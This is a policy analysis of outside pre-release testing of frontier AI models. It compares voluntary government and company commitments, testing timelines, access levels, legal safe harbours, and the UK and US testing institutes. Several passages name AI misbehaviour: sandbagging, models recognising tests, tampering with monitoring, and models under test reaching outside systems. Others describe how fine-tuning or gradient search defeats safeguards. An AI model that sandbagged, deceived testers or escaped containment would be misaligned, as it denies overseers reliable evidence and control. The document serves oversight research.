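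Testing after release is much less useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall or repair the copies that people already have. Testing before release therefore has to cover the modified versions others might make, as well as the model itself. The four texts set no earlier or stricter timing for such models.

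The outside review of OpenAI's retraining tests for gpt-oss began early. According to METR (2025), the first material OpenAI shared included preliminary results from a different model, o4-mini. But METR looked only at experiments on biological and chemical dangers and on cybersecurity, and it did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. An outsider would most need to answer that question, because nobody can reverse the release.

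### How many days do outside testers get?

None of the four texts sets a minimum testing time. For comparison, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, testers can often find only the obvious problems. They can run existing tests, but they usually lack time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

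In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, as summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives the figures as six months for GPT-4 and a few days for the new o3 model. When the newsletter Obsolete asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

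The published record is more mixed. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some entries by hand. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before launch |
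| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

So "days" understates the time METR had with o3, though other testers may well have had less. Testing time also hasn't declined steadily, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with the models of the previous autumn. But after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 comes close to the European yardstick, and the testing periods listed for 2026 are short. The list includes only models with a disclosed figure, so it can't show what is typical.

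Even these figures can make the process look better than it was, because a company also needs time to act on what testers find. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its launch and delivered preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release. A serious finding that late would have forced OpenAI to choose between a hurried fix and a public delay.

Sometimes evaluators get too little time to reach any conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch, and had even less time for testing. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic could truthfully report that it had given an outside evaluator access before release, but the public learned almost nothing from that access.

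The pressure comes largely from the pace of releases. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi complained that Anthropic was now releasing models every month or two while outside testers got only days. Anthropic has been fairly open about this, acknowledging that UK AISI and Apollo had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice". Yet Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that in September 2026 the company gave UK AISI no pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

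Companies have a case for short tests, though it is much weaker for a new flagship model. Charnock and colleagues accept that longer tests take up staff time and can delay a release, and that a minor update may need only a basic check. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks, as before, while models were also becoming better at recognising when they were being tested. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the windows were short because companies grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he said, which makes it awkward for a tester to insist on another three weeks.

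## On what terms were outside testers to get access?

An outside tester has to settle more than time with a developer. Suppose a group of virologists agrees to check whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Before starting, the group needs to know how much of the model it can access and whether it can use a version with weaker safeguards. It needs enough computing budget to run its tests more than once. It also has to agree with the developer on what it must keep secret, who keeps the test secure, who pays, and whether the virologists could be sued or banned for asking the model about pathogens. The group will want to know whether it may publish its findings and whether a bad finding could delay the release.

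Counting time, that makes ten terms. The table sets out what the four texts contain on each.

| Term | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access level | Nothing | "Traceability" of data and decisions, with no duty to show testers the records | Nothing | Nothing |
| Versions with reduced safeguards | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
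| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Computing budget | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Confidentiality | Red-teaming consistent with "contractual obligations" (September 2023 text) | Reporting should protect intellectual property | Governments plan to share results where they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately" | Companies may withhold some information from the public but should share more with "trusted actors" |
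| Security | Limits on who can reach unreleased model weights | "Secure environments" for testing, limited access to weights | Nothing on testing | Security controls for unreleased weights |
| Legal protection | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Pay | Bounties or prizes for reporting flaws | The same, as an option | Nothing | Unspecified incentives for reporting flaws |
| Right to publish | The company publishes | The developer publishes | Nothing | The company publishes, with exceptions |
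| Effect on release | Nothing | No rule on delay | Nothing | No deployment if the company cannot keep risks below its own thresholds |

Where a text addresses the terms of access, it mostly leaves the company in control. The companies promised the White House that they would publish the results of adversarial testing, but this gives outside testers no right to publish their own findings. The Seoul companies made the strongest commitment on release. In AGORA's copy of paragraph IV, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk is below them.

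The texts contain more about restricting access to a model's internals than about giving testers access to them. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In the July 2023 text, the White House recorded a promise to limit access to unreleased weights "to those whose job function requires it". This is a sensible precaution against theft. An outside tester could argue that her job requires such access, but the company would decide.

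The G7 governments came closer to helping testers when they asked developers, in order to support testing, to "seek to enable traceability, in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions". With such records, the virologists could check whether the developer had removed virology papers from the training data, and focus their questions on whatever was left. But the governments did not ask developers to give the records to outsiders.

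Details such as computing budgets belong in a contract between the company and the tester rather than in a short political text, but outsiders rarely see those contracts. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually negotiate them case by case and in confidence, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI has at least published excerpts from its agreements. Governments can disclose just as little as companies. The US administration, for example, decided not to publish the terms of the review framework it agreed with developers in August 2026.

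### What the Seoul companies agreed to share

Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments deals most directly with what outsiders may see. In it, the companies promised to be open with the public about how they carry out their other commitments, except where the information would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still share more detailed information" of this kind with "trusted actors", including their home governments or an appointed body, "as appropriate".

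This could help a tester a good deal, because if a company shares the results of its unpublished tests, outsiders can spend their limited days on different ones. But the paragraph covers information about how a company is keeping its commitments, and a company could share plenty of that without giving anyone access to the model. The company also decides who counts as trusted. The companies named home governments as an example but did not name independent research groups, so the virologists might not receive any of this information.

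Some secrecy is clearly right, since nobody should publish a list of the pathogen questions a model answers well. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to a regulator, and that the public get a redacted version with the auditor's conclusions. Under paragraph VII, the public hears from the company, with more information shared privately with the trusted actors. No one has promised that outside testers may tell the public their conclusions.

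### What each level of access can reveal

Suppose first that the virologists have only the access a paying customer has. They ask the model 100 questions about the hard steps of growing a virus, and it answers none of them. One filter may have blocked the questions before they reached the model, or another may have blocked its answers. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, or the model may know too little to help. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that it is hard to tell from outside which part of a closed system produced a refusal.

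The virologists can therefore report that the product refuses, but they cannot tell whether the dangerous ability is absent or blocked. The difference matters because a blocked ability comes back as soon as somebody gets past the block or steals the model.

Now the developer switches off the filters, and the model still refuses 90 of the questions, so those refusals must come from the model itself. Next the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. This version answers all 100 questions, and the virologists judge 70 of the answers correct, which shows that the original model had the ability too. If only five answers had been correct, the ability would probably be missing, though the group might have asked the questions badly, or the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.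 Reading the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) can help distinguish these cases.

The virologists only sent prompts and read the responses, so their access still counts as black-box. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only versions, switchable filters and the chain of thought into the lowest of their three recommended access levels, which they consider suitable for a minor update or a low-risk model. By that standard, an ordinary customer's access is below the minimum.

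Grey-box access also lets testers see some of a model's inner workings. A language model writes text piece by piece and gives every possible next piece a probability, but an ordinary user sees only the piece it picks. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who asks 500 times has only about a 39% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

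Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning as grey-box access when testers can use their own data. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It also shows what a determined attacker could do with a model whose weights are public or whose developer sells fine-tuning as a service. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

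White-box access lets a tester examine the whole system. She can read the model's activations, the values inside the network as it processes a prompt. She can also compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. Gradients let her search systematically for an input that breaks the safeguards instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, began as white-box attacks on open models.

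White-box access can also give testers better evidence that a model lacks a particular failure. Prompting can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of prompts can show that there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A black-box tester can look for pandering in conversations, but a white-box tester can check whether the model's internal state distinguishes conservative from liberal users at all. If it doesn't, that is much better evidence that the model won't pander in this way than a set of conversations without pandering. These methods are still immature, and as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model. The case for using it on frontier models is mostly inferred from open models.

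Even full access to a model does not show how the developer built it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, training data, code and internal test results. Charnock and colleagues grade how much of this information a tester gets, from minimal to comprehensive, and treat access to the model separately. At the minimal end, a company might only confirm that its own results do not contradict the tester's, as OpenAI once did for METR. At the comprehensive end, it hands over full internal reports and transcripts, so the tester can check how good the company's own tests were.

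Researchers draw the lines between these levels in different places. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count access to some of the model's internal scores as black-box. A company that reports giving a tester "black-box access" therefore tells the public very little unless it lists what the tester could do. Casper and colleagues concluded that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The White House companies promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures, and the Hiroshima code calls for developers to publish details of their evaluations, but none of the four texts specifically calls for companies to publish what access an outside tester had.

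### Is prompting enough?

There is a respectable case for modest access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an informative audit, arguing that such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Google went further in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI law, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

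The argument from practice is right about the product on sale. The obvious way for a hospital to find out whether a chatbot gives its patients bad advice is to test it as patients will use it. The argument is much weaker for the dangers at the top of the White House and Hiroshima lists, such as biological weapons. Testing the finished product with its safeguards on mostly measures the safeguards, and the worry is what happens when somebody gets past them.

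Access also interacts with the other terms, such as the length of the test. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester with a week to work will hardly have time to read extensive internal documents. Seeing the model's probabilities can partly make up for a short test, because the tester needs fewer samples to get a reliable result. But even a tester with the full training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) by prompting.

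### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues start instead from how sure the public needs to be. In January 2026 they proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. Each level specifies how deep the auditors' access goes, how much time they have, and how far they trust what the company says. Brundage and colleagues estimated the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
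|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, filters on or off, some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, staff interviews, samples of training and testing logs | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
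| 3. High | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing had found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but she would be taking the company's word for almost everything else. At the second level, she could say that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. She could rule out deliberate cheating by a well-funded company only at the fourth level, the standard that Brundage and colleagues think an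 arms-control treaty on AI might need.

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they called the first level "the peak of current practices". They thought the second could be ready by the middle of 2026 with some investment, but the third and fourth would not be ready before 2027. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, which would gain from a market in audits. The levels are still useful, because an auditor who uses them has to state what she did not check.

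The voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024 set no comparable minimum. A company would satisfy the external red-teaming pledge by hiring a few experts to send prompts to one version of a model, with the filters on and no documents provided, but that access would fall short of even the first level.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because even an accurate test of one model can mislead the public about the risk. A developer might give testers its best-behaved flagship model while its staff use an internal tool with far broader permissions. Companies that made the White House and Seoul commitments framed their red-teaming pledges around models and systems, so they did not promise outside scrutiny of the organisation itself.

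### The case for giving testers less

Companies have good reasons to limit testers' access. Charnock and colleagues describe how researchers have used a model's output probabilities to work out hidden details of its size and design that a rival would like to know. A tester may learn how to beat a safety filter, and criminals could use that method if it leaked. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

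Other industries have dealt with similar problems. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An AI developer could likewise bring testers to its premises. It could also keep the model on its servers and let testers run their analyses through a controlled interface, or give them a mock version to prepare tests on and then run those tests on the real model itself. Contracts can include penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a greater risk to trade secrets than outside testers, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

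That last point is a good answer to concerns about trade secrets but a weaker one to concerns about misuse. Some of the technical safeguards also aren't ready. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed a secure interface that gives auditors everything they need, partly because some seemingly harmless outputs would let a tester reconstruct the model's parameters. Brundage and colleagues report a promising trial in which Anthropic and UK AISI used secure hardware to protect both the developer's and the tester's secrets, but it covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

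The strength of the security objection therefore depends on the level of access. It is serious for white-box testing, but much less convincing as a reason to refuse a trusted tester a helpful-only version that runs on the company's own servers, since the weights stay there. Charnock and colleagues judge that even their middle level, which adds fine-tuning and output probabilities, is "clearly within reach" of frontier developers, and note that companies have offered some of these features before.

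Money and staff time are more practical worries. The fee for a first-level audit is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue but heavy for a small developer. Staff time may be scarcer than money. Employees have to set up the accounts, answer questions and redact documents, often while they are also preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle all contact with testers and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

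When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can. Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill would find that hard. A contract that gave them the right to publish any refusal would work better.

### What counts as a secure environment?

The G7 governments wanted testing to "take place in secure environments" but did not define the phrase. In 2023 the natural reading was an environment that protects the model from theft and the developer's secrets from leaks. Brundage and colleagues also want the environment to protect the tester, by stopping the developer from watching or influencing the tests. A developer that saw the questions could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

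In several incidents in 2026, models under test reached outside systems, in one case after a third-party tester had misconfigured the environment (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A secure environment now has to contain the model as well as keep intruders out. The code's drafters probably did not have containment in mind, but their wording is broad enough to cover it.

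It also makes the other terms harder to settle. The most informative tests often use a capable model with its safeguards off, which is the most dangerous kind if it escaped, so better access requires stronger containment. A developer could reasonably respond by insisting that all testing happen on its own systems. This might protect bystanders, but it would also make it easier for the developer to watch the tests and leave testers less independent. The alternative is for the contract to state who builds the environment, who checks it before the test begins, who monitors it, and who pays if something goes wrong, all of which the G7 governments left open.

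### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Researchers whom no company has invited test models after release, using ordinary accounts whose terms generally forbid the requests a red-teamer needs to make. Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also described researchers who studied milder problems to stay out of trouble, or who shared serious findings only with friends. These descriptions came from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it was.

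Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbours" for outside testers. The legal one is a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for doing so. Because criminals could also claim to be researchers, they suggested that universities or non-profits could vouch for genuine researchers, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal to anyone they suspend.

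More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. FAS, an American science policy organisation, connected this to the White House pledge to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, and wrote that almost a year after the pledge, few of the companies that made it had lived up to it. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave safety researchers any concrete protection. A company could therefore offer a prize for reporting unsafe behaviour while threatening, in its terms of service, to ban people who looked for it.

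In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that companies adopting it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised. They also agree not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if a third party makes a claim, CyberScoop reported. Brundage and colleagues also want governments and developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless testers stay liable for the damage they do.

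HackerOne's version binds only the companies that adopt it. It removes much of the legal risk for researchers who test those companies' products, but it does not require the companies to give them a helpful-only version, internal documents or access before release.

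## What did governments themselves undertake to do?

Before a company can give a frontier model to government testers, the government needs people who know how to test it, computers to run the tests on, and an organisation to employ the testers. Governments used cautious verbs to describe their own role, and much of what they promised was not testing.

| Text | What governments said they would do | Role for the state in testing |
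|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | "continue to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation" | None |
| Hiroshima code | "commit to develop proposals" for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" | None |
| Bletchley testing statement | "recognise their increasing role" in outside evaluations; "plan, depending on their circumstances, to invest" in public testing capability; "explore" staff exchanges; "work towards shared methodologies" | Seeing that outside evaluations happen, and building the capacity to test |
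| Seoul commitments | Nothing | Possible source of results and advice, with no duty to provide either |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (a separate text, by governments only) | "intend to coordinate our efforts"; "shared ambition" to develop an international network | Praise for public institutes that test |

The administration put its own promises in the introduction to the White House text, ahead of the companies' eight commitments. It promised to "take" executive action but only to "pursue" legislation, because a president needs Congress to pass a law. The fact sheet in AGORA's copy says the administration was "currently developing an executive order", and Biden signed one in October 2023. The administration did not offer to test any models. The Associated Press wrote in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that companies under Biden had agreed to share details of their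 models with a new division of the Commerce Department. The July 2023 text contains no such promise, and the division did not exist until that November.

"Commit" is arguably the firmest verb that governments applied to themselves in any of the four texts. But the G7 governments committed only to developing proposals for tools to help organisations "stay accountable" for following the code. Such tools track what a company does rather than what its model can do. The governments kept this promise about 15 months later, when the OECD opened its reporting scheme.

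At Bletchley the governments went further, though not very firmly. In the UK government's record of the session, they "plan" to invest in testing. They also "will plan to" work together on several things, which is only an intention to plan. They would "explore arrangements for skills exchange and secondments", so staff from one country's testing body might work temporarily at another's. They would develop shared standards "in due course". No government named a sum of money, a number of staff or a deadline for any of this.

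The British part of the statement is more definite. The UK "has launched" its institute, and the institute's first milestone "will be" to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024. An outsider could check this commitment because it includes a named body, a task and a rough date.

A week later Scully repeated to Parliament the stronger claim that countries had "committed" to state-led evaluation. But he also called the plan to invest in public capability a "shared ambition", which is closer to the wording of the testing statement. The investment was meant to let governments "directly scrutinise from a technical standpoint".

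### What governments said at Seoul

The Seoul commitments apply only to companies. AGORA's copy mentions governments as bodies that a company might hear from or share information with, but it contains no promises by governments. Governments issued their own statements in three separate documents, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.

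The European Union and the leaders of the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session agreed to the Seoul Declaration and the Statement of Intent annexed to it. In the declaration, they "support" efforts to create or expand safety institutes and other bodies, including supervisory ones. In the statement, they "commend" the work of building institutes that research, test or write guidance, and express a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. Those steps "may include" strengthening one another's testing capacity and writing evaluations jointly, "where appropriate", so a government could do neither and still act consistently with the statement.

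The third document came from the larger group of ministers who met the next day. They "plan" to share evaluation datasets and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing. They also plan to work out at what point the risks from a frontier model become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France. This is one of the few items in the governments' texts with a date, but it concerns setting the threshold, and someone would still have to test models against it.

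The plan to invest in testing capability therefore comes from Bletchley. At Seoul, the leaders acknowledged the earlier statement, so they had not dropped the plan, but they did not strengthen it.

### A testing role without a right to the model

Of the four texts, only the Bletchley testing statement gives governments a role in testing, and none obliges a company to hand over a model for them to test.

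A government could fail to test a new model without either it or the company breaking a promise. If the government has capable testers but the company refuses them access, the company can still keep its White House pledge by using experts it hired itself. Refusing also breaks no Seoul commitment, since there are no government results for the company to consider. At Bletchley, the company joined in recognising the importance of collaboration on testing but accepted no duty to supply a model. If the company offers the model but the government has nobody able to test it, the government can say that its circumstances did not allow it to invest in testing, since it planned to do so only "depending on [its] circumstances".

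The companies' separate promises to cooperate with the UK institute would fill part of the gap, but the testing statement does not include them, and Scully's account does not name the companies or give any terms.

The gap was understandable. A duty to hand over models would have needed a law, and Sunak had said that the UK would not rush to regulate. Requiring companies to submit models to an institute that had only just opened would also have achieved little at first. But the voluntary approach makes the state's capacity more important. A government that can't demand access to a model needs testers useful enough that companies want to let them in, for instance because they know things about weapons or hacking that the companies don't. If it underfunds them, it may lose access as well as expertise.

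### How the UK built its institute

On the day of the testing session, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan wrote to a House of Lords committee that the UK government was turning its Frontier AI Taskforce into a more permanent body (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). She called it the first state-backed organisation focused on the safety of advanced AI. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". Ministers had explained the thinking in the new body's founding document, where they wrote that the release of ChatGPT had taken everyone by surprise.

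The taskforce was also responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the country's AI capabilities. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the institute took over the research and evaluations, while the science and technology department kept the rest. The testers therefore did not also have to promote the technology, though the separation was limited because the institute is part of the same department.

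The institute is not a regulator and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, "will not make government policy". If it finds a model dangerous, it can tell ministers, but someone else has to act on the finding.

In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised the institute's researchers use of the AI Research Resource, an expanding £300 million public computing network. That figure covers the whole network, which the institute would share with other users, and is not the institute's budget.

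### How the US institute differed

The Commerce Department founded the American institute in the same month, at Biden's direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. To bring in knowledge it lacked, the institute set up a taskforce with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

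American testers have had much less money than their British counterparts. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the US centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million. Of this, $10 million came from Congress and the rest was one year's share of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer reported that the UK institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press left out the loan and put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both estimates imply that the UK spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

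At Bletchley, governments accepted a role in outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States had the largest job, and it has funded that work poorly. This doesn't breach the Bletchley statement, because the governments never said how much they would invest.

Despite its small budget, the US centre was widely thought, according to Transformer, to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But the companies' safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited the UK institute with finding several weaknesses and the US centre with none. Secrecy could explain some of that difference, since a company may be unable to publish what a government tester tells it.

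### New names and missions in 2025

Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute. In 2023 Scully had told Parliament that it would explore risks from "bias and misinformation" to loss of control, and the new name suggests a narrower range of risks. But its core work seems to have survived. It still lists testing leading systems before release among its main activities, along with more than £15 million in research grants.

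The American change was greater. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, relaunched the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had held innovators back "under the guise of national security". The new centre would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure, as Mitchell quotes him. Evaluating AI can conflict with promoting it. If CAISI finds that an American company's model would help someone attack a power station, publishing the finding is good evaluation but may hurt the company's sales. The UK had given a different team the job of promoting AI.

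CAISI continued testing after Lutnick redefined its mission. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer that it was testing frontier models as it had under Biden, and NIST reported that the interagency taskforce had kept growing.

But he could redefine it alone, because Congress had never written the centre's duties into law. Transformer described two proposed laws. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI's existing work a legal basis and raise its funding to $20 million. The Great American AI Act, a more ambitious draft, would authorise $100 million and let the centre license private auditors, but as of July 2026 nobody had formally introduced it. A legal mandate would make CAISI harder for a later administration to dismantle, although it would not by itself give the centre a right to see a company's model.

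CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

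### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its report. Officials described the change as a pause while the administration implemented a new executive order on AI. They were increasingly worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its evaluations inside the government.

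Trump had signed an order on 2 June telling the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials told the Journal that this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that carrying out Trump's AI policy was a "whole-of-government effort".

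Some of the objections came from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe products, citing CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. He accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed, and wanted the two bodies to work together. The signed version (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) cites the Journal's article, so it doesn't independently confirm the halt. But in November the Associated Press also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing.

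Security is a good reason to withhold some material. A report that explained how to get a working cyberattack out of Mythos would do harm, and officials could reasonably want time to agree on rules for what to release. Security is a weaker reason to withhold everything. CAISI could publish its overall judgement of a model without the method, which is roughly what Budd asked for. UK AISI also works with its country's security agencies and still publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report.

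The halt also limits what the public can learn from government testing. In 2023 Scully told Parliament that the UK would "seek to make the work of the Safety Institute widely available". When CAISI tests a model and says nothing, its work may still protect the public if officials act on it, but people outside the government can't tell whether they did.

### Moving CAISI closer to the White House

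By October CAISI was renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The new name probably reveals little about the centre's work, since the order covered every department.

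A change in who supervises CAISI's staff matters more. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

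A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was that problems working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make decisions on AI. The administration's decision earlier in 2026 to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models supports this. CAISI appears to have done its testing only days beforehand, and Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers a partial precedent, since the UK institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer counts such links among the reasons for the institute's influence.

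Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in charge of such institutions. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI. Neither source gives an example of the White House changing a CAISI result. But Cairncross, one of the two men due to supervise the officials, was among those who had told the centre to stop publishing.

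CAISI was already exposed to politics, although the Associated Press calls it "an independent division". It has always belonged to a department whose head the president appoints, and that head rewrote its mission in 2025. CAISI is independent of AI companies in the sense that they don't choose or pay its staff. That addresses Sunak's worry about companies marking their own homework, but CAISI has no similar protection from the government.

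The Associated Press compares CAISI with the US agency that crash-tests cars. That agency also answers to a member of the president's cabinet, but it publishes its crash data, so a carmaker, a journalist or a rival laboratory can spot a result that looks wrong. CAISI could have moved closer to the White House with much less risk to its credibility if it had still been publishing.

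## Which government has a claim to test a given model?

Companies build most frontier models in one country and sell them in dozens. When a British hospital uses an American chatbot, the US government has the most influence over the developer, but British patients bear some of the risk. The governments at Bletchley gave the main role in outside testing to the country where a developer builds the model. The companies at Seoul referred instead to the country where the developer has its headquarters. The White House commitments and the Hiroshima code give no government priority.

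### Developing countries, deploying countries and home governments

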